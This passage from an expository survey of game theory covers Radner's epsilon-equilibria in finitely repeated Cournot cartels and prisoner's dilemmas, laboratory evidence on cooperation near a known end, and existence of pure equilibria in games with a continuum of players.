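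A hundred firms with only a hundred periods left cannot hold the price at 1/2 until the end. They can still hold it at 0.2, about twenty times the Cournot price, because a firm that breaks the agreement gains 0.92 in total, which is less than the total tolerance of 1. Ten thousand firms with a hundred periods left can hold a price of at most about 0.02.

Cleverer strategies cannot rescue the cartel in a crowded industry. Suppose the price in some period is p. Any firm could produce np/2 units in that period, which would lower the price by at most p/2 and so earn the firm at least np²/4. The whole industry never earns more than n/4 in a period, so from that period to the end at least one firm earns no more than 1/4 per period on average, or T/4 altogether. That firm could take the np²/4 and then shut down. In an ε-equilibrium the switch cannot gain more than Tε, so np²/4 is at most T/4 + Tε,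 and therefore

p ≤ √((1 + 4ε)T/n).

The bound holds in every period of every pure-strategy ε-equilibrium. Over a hundred periods, the price can never exceed 0.102 if there are ten thousand firms, or 0.0102 if there are a million.

This depends on how much it costs a firm to expand. In the hundred-firm example, a firm that breaks the cartel agreement raises its output from half a unit to more than 25 units at no cost. With the rising cost q²/2 from the previous section, a firm never gains more than 1/18 by breaking the agreement, however many firms there are, so at ε = 0.01 six periods are enough to sustain a cartel of a million firms. In that market, adding firms does not move the ε-equilibria towards competition unless ε shrinks too.

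### A gain that looks small only from the start

In a ten-firm cartel, a firm that breaks the agreement in the cartel's last period triples its profit for that period. This gain counts as small only because Radner averages it over a lifetime of at least 51 periods. Mailath and colleagues object to this averaging and illustrate the problem with a two-player prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

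| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The periods run from 0 to N, and each period's delay multiplies a payoff by δ. Both players use trigger strategies, cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on. If δ is above 1/2, the only profitable deviation is to defect in period N, which yields 3 instead of 2. Discounted to the start of the game, that extra 1 is worth δᴺ. With δ = 0.95, this falls below 0.01 once N reaches 90, so cooperation throughout a 91-period game is a 0.01-equilibrium. When period 90 arrives, though, a player can raise that period's payoff by half by defecting.

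Radner's definition measures the gain from deviating *ex ante*, at the start of the game. Mailath and colleagues propose a *contemporaneous* measure, taken at the moment of the deviation, under which cooperation disappears. In the last period, defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, so for any ε below 1 both players must defect (leaving aside lotteries that cooperate with a very small probability). Since both will defect in the last period anyway, defecting in the period before also gains 1, and the same reasoning applies back to period 0, as it does for exact equilibrium.

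Another of their examples has a single player, who can pay a cost of 1 at any date, for no benefit, or never pay it. Never paying is best, but a plan to pay in 90 periods is ε-optimal ex ante, because at δ = 0.95 the discounted cost is less than 0.01. A player who reconsiders at that date will not pay.

The distinction also matters for an analyst who interprets ε as the error in the model's payoffs. Mailath and colleagues prove that any contemporaneous ε-equilibrium in pure strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game with nearly the same payoffs. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to be exact best replies after every possible history, including those the players never expect to reach. The result need not be true of an ex ante ε-equilibrium. Cooperation in period 90 would be exactly optimal only if the analyst had misjudged that period's payoffs by a large amount.

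The appropriate measure depends on when the players decide. A head office that sets its sales managers' policy for the next ten years and never revisits it gives up only the ex ante loss, while a firm that reviews its output every quarter will see the full gain from a breach. The objection also has less force when there are few firms. With two firms in the illustration, a breach in the last period raises that period's profit from 0.25 to 0.281, a gain a manager might well forgo, whereas with a hundred firms it multiplies the profit by 25.

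Radner offered an alternative definition in the 1980 paper (p. 153). Mailath and colleagues explain in a footnote that under this definition a firm reconsiders its options in each period, comparing its average profit over that period and all the remaining ones. A cartel can still last a long time, but it must end while enough periods remain to dilute the gain from a breach. With ten firms and ε = 0.01, that means 51 periods, counting the current one. In an industry that lasts 200 periods, the cartel can survive for 150 and must then give way to 50 periods of Cournot competition. In one that lasts 1,000 periods, it can survive for 950.

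Neither version of Radner's result holds if the lifetime is fixed while ε shrinks to zero. Mailath and colleagues show that in any finite game, once ε is small enough, the only pure-strategy ε-equilibria under either the ex ante or the contemporaneous measure are subgame-perfect equilibria. Radner gets cooperation for arbitrarily small ε by letting the lifetime grow fast enough as ε falls.

### Long games and endless ones

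If two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma above forever, trigger strategies are an exact equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, because a defector gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later period. With a known last period, the only exact equilibrium is permanent defection, even if that period is a million rounds away. Cooperation can therefore be an exact equilibrium in an endless game but not in a very long finite one, although a player who discounts the future would hardly notice the difference between them.

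Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1983 that ε-equilibrium closes this gap for games that are *continuous at infinity*, meaning that what happens in the far future has almost no effect on payoffs measured at the start. Bounded payoffs and discounting are enough to ensure this. As Mailath and colleagues report the theorem, a set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinite game exactly when it is the limit of ex ante ε-equilibria of finite versions, as their length grows without bound and ε shrinks to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.95, cooperation throughout is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.0059 when the game has 101 periods and for ε = 0.000035 when it has 201.

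The theorem fails with the contemporaneous measure, because every finite version of the game then permits only defection. Mailath and colleagues criticise Radner's definition for measuring ε from the start of the game, but this feature also lets a long finite game resemble an endless one. That is a good reason to use his measure if one believes that an industry with a distant but certain end behaves much like one with no end.

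### Do people cooperate until a known end is near?

In 1952 Merrill Flood published an informal experiment with a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, and quoted John Nash's comments on it. Nash pointed out that permanent defection was the only equilibrium, but he expected the players to come close to a trigger strategy, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

Later experiments have mostly supported this. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) summarises several in which subjects played a series of ten-round games against different opponents. Most subjects cooperated in the early rounds, but cooperation began to break down around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

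Friedman and Oprea set out to test an explanation from a 1986 paper by Radner. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma earn 10 per round if they cooperate and y if they defect, while a lone defector earns x and the other player earns 0. If a player plans to cooperate until the last possible moment and the opponent defects sooner, the player loses x − 10 by not defecting first, and y in the round when the opponent unexpectedly defects. The total loss, x + y − 10, is the same whenever the opponent defects. A player who defects too early loses 10 − y for every round of cooperation given up. In a long game, then, holding out is nearly a best reply to any opponent who cooperates until some cutoff round and then defects, and the player does not need to guess the cutoff.

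The same calculation implies that people should cooperate more when they can react faster, since a player whose partner defects takes the loss only until they react. Friedman and Oprea randomly paired students for 60-second periods, with a new partner each period and 32 periods per session. Some students could switch between cooperation and defection at any time and saw the other player's choice at once. Others played eight rounds of 7.5 seconds, and a third group made a single choice. Payoffs and period length were the same for all three groups. In the free-switching sessions, the median reaction to a defection took about 0.6 seconds, or 1 per cent of the period.

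To turn Radner's reasoning into numbers, Friedman and Oprea assumed that each player starts by cooperating and picks a cutoff time, that the cutoffs are spread evenly over an interval at the end of the period, and that every cutoff in use does at least as well as cooperating to the end. If τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the period, the median pair should then cooperate for a fraction

1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y)

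of the time, or not at all when the formula gives a negative number. The table compares this with the median pair's actual behaviour in the last 20 periods.

| Payoffs | Free switching, predicted | Free switching, observed | Eight rounds, predicted | Eight rounds, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 14, y = 4 | 96.7% | 93.1% | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| x = 18, y = 4 | 95.8% | 89.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| x = 14, y = 8 | 90.1% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
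| x = 18, y = 8 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

With a single choice, the median rate of cooperation was zero for all four sets of payoffs. In the free-switching sessions, almost half the players never broke off mutual cooperation, and those who did typically stopped with less than three seconds to go. Friedman and Oprea then ran new sessions with the minute divided into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds. Cooperation never took hold with 2 or 4 rounds. It rose almost linearly as the rounds became shorter, and with 60 rounds it was close to the free-switching level. The formula fit these results closely. This is better evidence for the theory than the table, because the researchers had developed the theory after seeing the earlier data.

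The fit is weaker evidence about the size of ε. Holding out can cost at most (x + y − 10)τ, which was less than one cent per period in the free-switching sessions. In the eight-round sessions it was between 5 and 10 cents, out of the 50 cents that a minute of full cooperation paid. The theory allows ε to be as large as this loss, so the fit does not test whether people have a fixed tolerance. The predicted fall in cooperation comes from the extra assumptions about cutoffs. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that they have not fully justified those assumptions, and that the game has many other ε-equilibria. The experiment does support Radner's point that quitting too early costs a lot and quitting too late costs little.

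### Learning and reputation

If players in an ε-equilibrium are content with a small loss, they have no reason to change what they do, so cooperation should stay the same as they gain experience. Earlier experiments found changes in opposite directions. Selten and Stoecker (1986) found that players began to defect earlier as they gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller (1993) found that they began later.

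Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data on 340 subjects from five earlier studies and ran a new experiment at New York University. Subjects played 20 or 30 repeated games, each with a new, randomly chosen partner. Each game lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew which. The stage game had an "easy" and a "difficult" version, which differed in how much a defector gained and how much the victim lost. If we count the gain from one round of mutual cooperation over mutual defection as 1, defecting on a cooperator brought an extra 1 in the easy game and 2.5 in the difficult one, and the victim lost 1.42 and 2.83 respectively.

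| Game | Trust needed to cooperate | Cost of holding out, per round | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 0.30 | rose to nearly 90% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 0.60 | mostly 40–60% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.39 | 0.67 | mostly 40–60% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 0.85 | 1.33 | fell to about 20% |

Embrey and colleagues explain first-round choices using "trust needed", the probability that a player must attach to the partner using a trigger strategy, rather than always defecting, for a trigger strategy to earn as much as permanent defection. The next column shows Radner's loss from holding out, which is the defector's gain plus the victim's loss, divided by the number of rounds. Both measures rank the easy eight-round game first and the difficult four-round game last, with the other two close together, and first-round cooperation follows the same order.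 The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two accounts, and was not designed to. It does cast doubt on the popular explanation that people cooperate in longer games because they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. If that were the main reason, the difficult eight-round game should have produced more first-round cooperation than the easy four-round one, but it did not.

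The experiment also explains the earlier disagreement. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. With experience they settle on *threshold strategies*, in which they cooperate as long as the partner does up to some chosen round and defect from then on. This learning reduces erratic early defections, so average cooperation can rise for a while. Among pairs who cooperate in the first round, however, the breakdown of cooperation gradually comes earlier. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for the breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues found the same trend in the earlier data once the erratic play had died out.

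People do respond to small losses, then, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject, in which players update their beliefs about their partners' strategies after every game, and used it to simulate far more games than anyone could play in a laboratory. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent after long experience, and some cooperation survived even 1,000 games, though it was still declining. In the other three treatments, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. The size of the losses appears to explain the difference. In the easy eight-round game, some of the most popular strategies had only a small expected loss compared with the best one available. In the difficult eight-round game, always defecting was the best strategy and, by the end, the most common. On this evidence, people may stay at an ε-equilibrium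 for a long time but eventually move away from it.

A rival explanation is reputation. David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a committed conditional cooperator, even a fully rational and selfish player may cooperate until near the end to avoid revealing their selfishness. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative subjects from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster. Friedman and Oprea cite an experiment by Russell Cooper and others (1996) that found neither reputation nor altruism adequate. Cooperation declined steadily over the rounds, whereas the pure form of the reputation theory implies an abrupt collapse. Some cooperation also remained in the last round, when a selfish player has no reputation left to protect. A player who tolerates small losses might still cooperate then.

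The players may also be unsure when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation in an exact equilibrium. More generally, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone becomes approximately attainable. This explanation is plausible for real industries, where firms rarely know when the industry will close. It is less convincing for experiments whose instructions tell everyone the number of rounds.

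Subjects also seem to remember that the end is coming. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people what they expected their partners to do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas of finite and indefinite length. The subjects' beliefs were generally accurate, with some systematic errors, and they expected play to develop differently in the two kinds of game. Beliefs about the partner's strategy also varied considerably between people. This variation helps explain why cooperation does not unravel at once, since a player who expects the partner to cooperate until round seven has little reason to defect in round three.

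### Imitation in long Cournot markets

Players in the prisoner's dilemma have two actions each and a payoff table, but firms in a real market may not know how their profits depend on what they and others produce. Firms without this knowledge cannot work out how far they are from a best reply, and may copy each other instead. In *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, Armstrong and Huck (2010) review research on satisficing and imitation by firms.

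In a Cournot market, imitation works against collusion. All firms sell at the same price, so if they have equal costs and the price is above the cost of a unit, the firm that produces the most earns the most. When the others copy it, total output rises and the price falls. This continues until the price no longer exceeds the cost of another unit, which is the competitive outcome, even though each firm could by then earn more by producing less.

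Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran Cournot markets in which subjects did not know the payoff function but saw every firm's output and profit after each period. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 periods, as imitation would suggest. After about 100 periods it began to fall, and it continued past the static Cournot equilibrium to highly collusive levels. The researchers' models of how individual subjects adjusted their output suggest that subjects stopped copying the most profitable firm and began choosing in other ways.

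Radner's firms know their market and can collude from the first period, and the threat to their collusion is backward induction from the end of the game. In this experiment, firms colluded only late, after a long stretch of producing more than the static equilibrium output. Learning explains this order much better than tolerated losses do. Radner's theorem is compatible with a cartel of any duration, including none, so it does not predict the competitive phase or the later shift to collusion.

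## Games with a continuum of players

While Radner relaxed exact optimisation and kept the number of firms finite, other theorists kept exact optimisation and assumed a continuum of players. In the Cournot market without costs, a price-taking firm can gain 1/(4n) by halving its output, which is positive for every finite n. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, identified the same inconsistency throughout the theory of perfect competition. Economists assumed that no single trader could influence prices, but their models had finitely many traders, each of whom could.

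### Aumann's market

Aumann modeled a market with one trader for every number between 0 and 1. Totals then become integrals, and changing a function at a single point leaves its integral unchanged. In the Cournot market, let firm t produce q(t), so that the price is 1 − ∫q(t)dt. If every firm produces 1, the price is zero. If firm 0.3 halves its output, the price is still zero and the firm gains nothing. With any finite number of firms, price-taking is only an ε-equilibrium, but here it is an exact equilibrium.

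Aumann expected readers to find a continuum of traders outlandish, and compared it to fluid mechanics. Physicists treat water as continuous, though they know it consists of finitely many molecules, because calculus is far easier than tracking each molecule. He added that the model does not suit a market with a firm the size of General Motors. Such a market needs a model that combines individually significant traders with a continuum of small ones.

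The continuum also turns a limiting result into an exact one. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, in a finite market with a fixed number of types of trader, the core shrinks towards the competitive outcomes as the number of identical traders of each type grows. Soon afterwards, Aumann proved that the core and the set of competitive outcomes coincide in a market with a continuum of traders, who can all be different.

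Aumann (1964), in *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that a competitive equilibrium exists even if traders' preferences are not convex. A crowd of people who each want a flat in either of two cities can be divided between the cities, although no single person can be. The same idea explains why pure equilibria exist in games with a continuum of players.

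Aumann credited the idea of a continuum of players to John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley, whose 1961 work on "oceanic games" modelled voting by a few large voters and an ocean of tiny ones. They used the Shapley value, which assigns each player the average amount that player adds when the players join in random order. Aumann and Shapley later developed a general theory of such values, and Aumann (1975), in *Values of Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, showed that in a continuum market the value gives the same allocations as competition.

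### Schmeidler's game

All this work concerned markets or cooperative games. David Schmeidler extended it to games in which each player acts alone. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (*Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, 2020) recall that the problem came from Schmeidler's side job on a team advising on transport in Tel Aviv. Commuters driving into a city choose between bridges, and each cares only about how many others choose the same one. Nash equilibrium requires players to guess correctly what the others will do. This is easier for commuters than for most players, because they need to guess only the distribution of traffic, which is much the same every day.

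The results formed part of Schmeidler's 1969 dissertation and appeared in print as Schmeidler (1973), *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*. The players are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the weight of a group is its Lebesgue measure, which for an interval is its length. The players from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore make up 30 per cent of the population. *Nonatomic* means that the population has no atoms. An atom is a group that has positive weight but no part of smaller positive weight, such as a single large firm.

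Each player chooses from the same finite list of actions, 1 to n. A strategy profile g gives every player t a lottery over the actions, in which action i has probability gᵢ(t). The profile must be *measurable*, which for definite actions means that the group choosing each action has a well-defined weight. The average choice is the list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where

xᵢ = ∫ gᵢ(t) dt.

A profile is an equilibrium if almost every player uses only actions that are best against what everyone does, meaning that any exceptions have total weight zero. This is an (ε, δ)-equilibrium with ε and δ both zero. A few individuals may still make mistakes, since their actions don't affect anyone else's payoff.

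Schmeidler proved two theorems about these games:

- If each player's payoffs vary continuously with the whole profile, and the set of players who prefer one action to another is always measurable, an equilibrium exists. It may involve lotteries.
- If, in addition, each payoff depends only on the player's own action and the average x, there is an equilibrium in pure strategies.

The second theorem has no counterpart for finite games. In matching pennies, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the other player's, yet the game has no pure equilibrium.

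### How the proof works

For the second theorem, let uₜ(a, x) be what player t earns from action a when the average is x, and let Bₜ(x) be the set of actions that earn player t the most. Given any guess x about the average, each player t chooses a lottery over the actions in Bₜ(x). The set Γ(x) consists of all averages that these choices can produce.

An equilibrium is an average x* that belongs to Γ(x*), because the players' best replies to x* can then produce x*. Such a point exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used in 1950. The theorem requires Γ(x) to be convex, and it is, because a mixture of two lotteries over best actions is another lottery over best actions. It also requires that Γ not lose points in the limit, which follows from continuity, since an action that is best against averages arbitrarily close to x is also best against x. For the first theorem, Schmeidler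 needed a fixed point in the much larger space of whole profiles, so he used Irving Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem.

So far the players may still be using lotteries. To remove the lotteries, Schmeidler used a theorem on integrals of set-valued functions that Aumann had published in 1965. It implies that the set of averages the population can produce has no gaps, even if each player's set of permitted actions consists of separate points. So if players can reach an average with lotteries, they can also reach it by each picking one definite action.

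The reason is that the population can be split between profiles. To reach the average halfway between two pure profiles, f and g, half of the players should follow f and the rest g. Not every half will work, because the players who follow f may not be typical. A theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov from 1940 guarantees that a suitable half exists. Given any finite number of nonatomic measures on the population, some group has exactly half the total under every one of them. The theorem applies here because, with n actions, only finitely many totals have to be matched.

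The players can therefore replace their lotteries with definite actions from Bₜ(x*) without changing the average x*. Each player's payoff depends on the others' actions only through this average, so every player's action is still a best reply and the result is a pure equilibrium.

Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, give a shorter argument for this last step. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1951 that one can replace randomised decisions with definite ones without changing certain averages. Applied to Schmeidler's game, their result gives a pure profile with the same average choice and the same average payoff as the equilibrium in lotteries. In the original equilibrium, almost every player earns the most they can against x*, so the pure profile cannot give them more. If it gave less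 to a group of positive weight, the average payoff would fall, so almost everyone earns the maximum under the pure profile too.

### Two roads and a continuum of drivers

In the road example from the first section, the travel time is 2x on the narrow road and 1 − x on the wide one, where x is the share of drivers on the narrow road. The narrow road is best if x is below 1/3, and the wide road is best if x is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the two roads are equally good.

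| Guess about x | Best action | Shares that best replies can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | narrow road | 1 |
| Exactly 1/3 | either | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/3 | wide road | 0 |

The only guess that can come true is that 1/3 of drivers take the narrow road. This happens if every driver takes the narrow road with probability 1/3, or if drivers 0 to 1/3 take it and everybody else takes the wide one. Both are equilibria with the same traffic, but nobody randomises in the second.

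If the drivers differ, the indifference can disappear for almost all of them. Suppose driver t needs an extra t to reach the narrow road. That route then takes 2x + t, so it is better for drivers with t below 1 − 3x. Setting their share, 1 − 3x, equal to x gives x = 1/4. Drivers below 1/4 strictly prefer the narrow road and those above 1/4 strictly prefer the wide one. Only the driver at exactly 1/4 is indifferent, so no one has any reason to use a lottery.

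Schmeidler also derived Nash's theorem from his own. In matching pennies, for example, a crowd containing half the population takes the place of each player, and everyone plays against the average member of the other crowd. If half of each crowd shows heads, nobody can gain by switching. The shares of each crowd that choose heads and tails replace the probabilities in Nash's equilibrium. The same construction works for any finite game, using a slight extension of the second theorem in which payoffs may depend on the averages of finitely many separate groups.

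### A crowd that cannot balance itself

The restriction to averages matters. In *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, Khan, Rath and colleagues describe a many-player version of matching pennies in which players differ by age. Each player prefers tails if more of the younger players have chosen heads, and heads if more of them have chosen tails.

Let D(t) be the lead of heads over tails among players younger than t. It starts at zero. Whenever D is positive, players of that age choose tails and D falls, and whenever it is negative, they choose heads and D rises. So in a pure equilibrium D stays at zero, which means that exactly half of the players in every age interval, however narrow, choose heads. No measurable set contains exactly half of every interval, because any measurable set of positive length fills almost all of some short interval. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

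The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as Schmeidler's first theorem implies, in which every player tosses a fair coin. Lyapunov's theorem can't turn it into an equilibrium in pure strategies, because the theorem splits the players in half for only finitely many weightings at once, and this game needs a split that works for infinitely many age brackets.

In the finite version, the players can choose heads and tails alternately in order of age. Each is then either indifferent or choosing the rarer side, so this is an exact pure equilibrium. Every finite game in the sequence has such an equilibrium but the limit game has none, even though theorists introduced the continuum to make equilibria exact.

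### Equilibrium as a distribution

In 1984 Andreu Mas-Colell reformulated Schmeidler's game without naming the players at all. His version describes the population only by how payoff functions are distributed in it, for instance that 30 per cent of drivers have one payoff function and 70 per cent another. An equilibrium is a joint distribution τ of payoff functions and actions that meets two conditions:

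1. The payoff functions have the same distribution under τ as in the game.
2. With probability 1, a pair (u, a) drawn from τ has an action a that is best for a player with payoff function u, given the distribution of actions under τ.

The first road game has only one payoff function, and τ puts 1/3 of the population on the narrow road and 2/3 on the wide one. Mas-Colell proved that an equilibrium distribution exists whenever payoffs are continuous and the action set is compact, such as a finite list or an interval that includes its endpoints. The proof is easier than Schmeidler's because a mixture of two distributions is itself a distribution, so convexity needs no separate argument.

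The reformulation loses information about individuals. Carmona (2005) explains in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell* that an equilibrium distribution gives roughly the fraction of players with certain characteristics who choose each action, but not which players they are. This loss matters little when there are finitely many actions. Khan, Rath and Sun prove that if no single payoff function belongs to a positive fraction of the players, any equilibrium distribution can be rearranged so that players with the same payoff function choose the same action, without changing the overall distribution of actions. In the second road game, for example, the value of t determines which road each driver takes.

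### Too many actions

Firms choosing an output or a price have a continuum of actions. Khan, Rath and Sun's *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum of Players* (1994; journal version 1997) gives counterexamples showing that Schmeidler's pure-strategy theorem doesn't extend to such games in general, which settled a question open since 1973. A pure equilibrium still exists if the set of actions is countable. Carmona showed that one also exists with a continuum of actions if the players have only countably many different payoff functions.

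A variation on the balancing game, which is simpler than their examples, shows the difficulty. Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, and player t loses heavily by choosing anything other than t or −t. The sign now takes the place of heads or tails, and since the size of the number reveals the player's age, the distribution of actions reveals who chose which sign. If each player also prefers the sign that is rarer among younger players, a pure equilibrium again requires half of every age bracket to choose each sign. (To keep payoffs continuous, player t must give little weight to players whose ages are close to t or to zero.)

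An equilibrium distribution does exist, in which the actions are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and half of the players with each payoff function choose the positive number. No strategy can produce this distribution, because only one player has each payoff function and a single player can't be split between two actions. Carmona notes that the counterexamples by Khan, Rath and Sun also have an equilibrium distribution that no equilibrium strategy can produce.

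### Richer spaces of players

One reply is that the problem comes from using the interval from 0 to 1, which has too few measurable sets. Up to differences of zero length, every measurable set in it can be built from a countable list of intervals, so no set can be independent of all of them. In 1999, M. Ali Khan and Yeneng Sun proposed using Loeb spaces instead. These come from nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics with infinitely large whole numbers, and in many ways they behave like a very large finite population. With a Loeb space of players, exact pure equilibria exist for any compact set of actions.

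Later work identified the property that matters, which Konrad Podczeck calls *super-atomless* and others call *saturated*. A population has this property if no countable list of groups generates all the measurable groups in it, or in any part of it with positive weight. For any countable list of groups, a saturated population therefore has another group that contains exactly half of each. If that group chooses heads, the balancing game has a pure equilibrium. The players can still be the numbers from 0 to 1, as long as more sets of them count as measurable.

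Khan and Rath's paper on age-dependent games reports an earlier proof that a nonatomic player space is saturated if and only if every game on it with a given uncountable compact action set has a pure equilibrium. The paper adds a similar result for games where players also have traits such as age, and concludes that the ordinary interval is the wrong player space for such games.

In *On the Existence of Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Large Games* (2008), Carmona and Podczeck show that an equilibrium distribution exists for every game in a given class if and only if a pure equilibrium exists for every such game with a super-atomless population. The equivalence extends to approximate equilibria of large finite games, which Salim Rashid had studied in 1983. They conclude that a more general existence theorem is no reason to prefer one way of modelling a large game to another. This seems right as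 far as existence goes. Distributions are enough for an analyst who cares only about market totals, but finding out what each player does still requires strategies.

### A continuum of coin tosses

Lotteries in a nonatomic game raise a separate problem. When everyone tosses a fair coin, Schmeidler's definition sets the share of heads at 1/2 by averaging the probabilities. The law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in many independent tosses approaches 1/2, doesn't readily justify this for a continuum of players. The law should apply equally to the players in every interval, so those who toss heads would make up exactly half of every interval. As in the balancing game, such a set isn't measurable, so its weight is undefined. *Finite State Graphon Games with Applications to Epidemics* describes the same difficulty in a model of disease spread. If a continuum of independent random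 variables is jointly measurable in the usual setting, almost all of them are constants. The usual remedy in economics is again a richer probability space.

Mário Páscoa showed that the gap affects the equilibria themselves. Schmeidler averages the players' lotteries first and then computes payoffs. If the players randomise independently, one should instead compute payoffs for each realised outcome and then average them, which can give a different result. *Nash equilibrium and the law of large numbers* (1998) proves that equilibria under this second definition exist, and gives a condition on the continuity of payoffs under which the two definitions coincide.

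The problem is mostly harmless in games with finitely many actions and payoffs that depend only on the average, because these games have pure equilibria, in which no player randomizes. It becomes serious when players randomize in every equilibrium, or when chance enters in other ways, such as when each person independently risks catching a disease.

### Shapley's objection

Shapley raised a more basic objection in a conversation with Schmeidler in the early 1970s. The players are supposed to choose independently, but the game's definition allows only measurable profiles. In a certain mathematical sense, most sets of numbers between 0 and 1 are not measurable. If the players chose freely, the group choosing an action might have no defined weight, which would leave their payoffs undefined.

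Pradeep Dubey and Shapley later raised a related objection. By a theorem of Nikolai Lusin, a measurable function on the interval is continuous if one ignores a set of players of arbitrarily small weight. Outside that set, players who are close together on the line must choose nearly the same thing, though nothing in the description of the players explains this coordination.

Aumann had dismissed nonmeasurable sets in 1964 as too pathological to turn up in an economic model. This argument is more convincing for a market, where the analyst chooses how to describe the traders' tastes, than for a game, where the definition should cover anything the players might do. He had also remarked that the interval had no special significance and that any population without atoms would do.

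Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler take that remark literally and let every set of players be measurable. In their leading example, the players are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a group's weight is its long-run share of the population, so the even-numbered players have weight 1/2. Some groups have no definite long-run share, and the weights can be extended to them in many ways. Each player has weight zero, as in Schmeidler's game.

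This model gives up *countable additivity*, the rule that the weight of a countable collection of separate groups is the sum of their weights. The rule fails because countably many players of weight zero make up a population of weight 1. Weights still add up for finitely many groups, but Schmeidler's theorem relies on countable additivity, and without it exact equilibria may not exist.

Their example, which builds on one by Khan, Lei Qiao, Rath and Sun, has two actions. If x is the share of players choosing action 1, player t earns 1/t − x from action 1 and x − 1/t from action 2. So player t prefers action 1 when x is below 1/t. If x is above zero, all but finitely many players prefer action 2, which would make x zero. If x is zero, every player prefers action 1, which would make x 1. So no equilibrium exists, even if players can use lotteries.

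The finite version shows how the equilibrium disappears in the limit. With 10,000 players, it is an exact equilibrium for players 1 to 100 to choose action 1 and the rest action 2. The share choosing action 1 is then 1/100, just low enough for player 100 to choose it too. With a million players, the first thousand choose action 1, and their share is 1/1,000. As the number of players increases, the group grows but its share shrinks to zero, so a model that records only shares cannot distinguish it from an empty group.

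The game still has approximate equilibria. For ε = 0.01, let the first 199 players choose action 1 and everyone else action 2. The first 199 have weight zero, so x is zero and action 1 is their best choice. Each later player t could gain 2/t by switching, which is at most 0.01 because t is at least 200. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an ε-equilibrium in pure strategies exists for every positive ε if the payoffs are equicontinuous, meaning that one bound limits how sharply any player's payoff responds to the distribution of actions. This requirement is mild, since it always holds when each player's payoff is an average over the others' actions and the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, however much the players' tastes differ.

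They also propose an *ε-estimated equilibrium*, which puts the tolerance in the players' beliefs instead of their payoffs. Every player chooses an exact best reply to some belief about what the others do, and the belief may be wrong as long as it fits what the player can observe to within ε. Suppose the players in the example observe only their own payoffs. Player 200 may believe that 0.75 per cent of the others choose action 1, which makes action 2 the best reply, with an expected payoff of 0.0025. The true share is zero and the actual payoff is −0.005, so the belief is off by 0.0075, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. Different assumptions about what players observe give different versions of the concept, including one in which they see only their neighbours' actions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the error as what remains after many rounds of learning, so their players are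 rational but not yet fully informed.

This answers Shapley's objection, but it gives up the exact equilibria that were the main attraction of a continuum. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the paper by Khan, Qiao, Rath and Sun shows that this loss is unavoidable, because exact equilibria exist for every game on a nonatomic population only if its weights are countably additive. Theorists can keep exact equilibria by restricting the profiles they allow, or allow every profile and accept ε-equilibria.

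## What an equilibrium of the continuum game says about finite games

Real games have finitely many players, so a continuum game is useful only if its equilibria resemble those of large finite games. As the number of players grows, exact equilibria of the finite games usually approach an equilibrium of the limit game. But the limit game can also have an equilibrium that is not close to any exact equilibrium of a large finite game, and in that case only ε-equilibria approach it.

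### From finite games to the limit game

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on their own action and on the share of players choosing each action. Suppose the number of players N grows, each game is in an exact equilibrium, and the joint distribution of payoff functions and actions converges. One player's switch changes the shares by at most 1/N, so if payoffs vary continuously with the shares, a player's own effect on the shares stops mattering as N grows. In the limit, almost every player's action is therefore best against the limiting shares, which is the definition of equilibrium in the continuum game.

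The argument also works if players in the N-player game can gain up to εₙ by deviating, as long as εₙ tends to zero. Limits of such ε-equilibria are therefore exact equilibria too.

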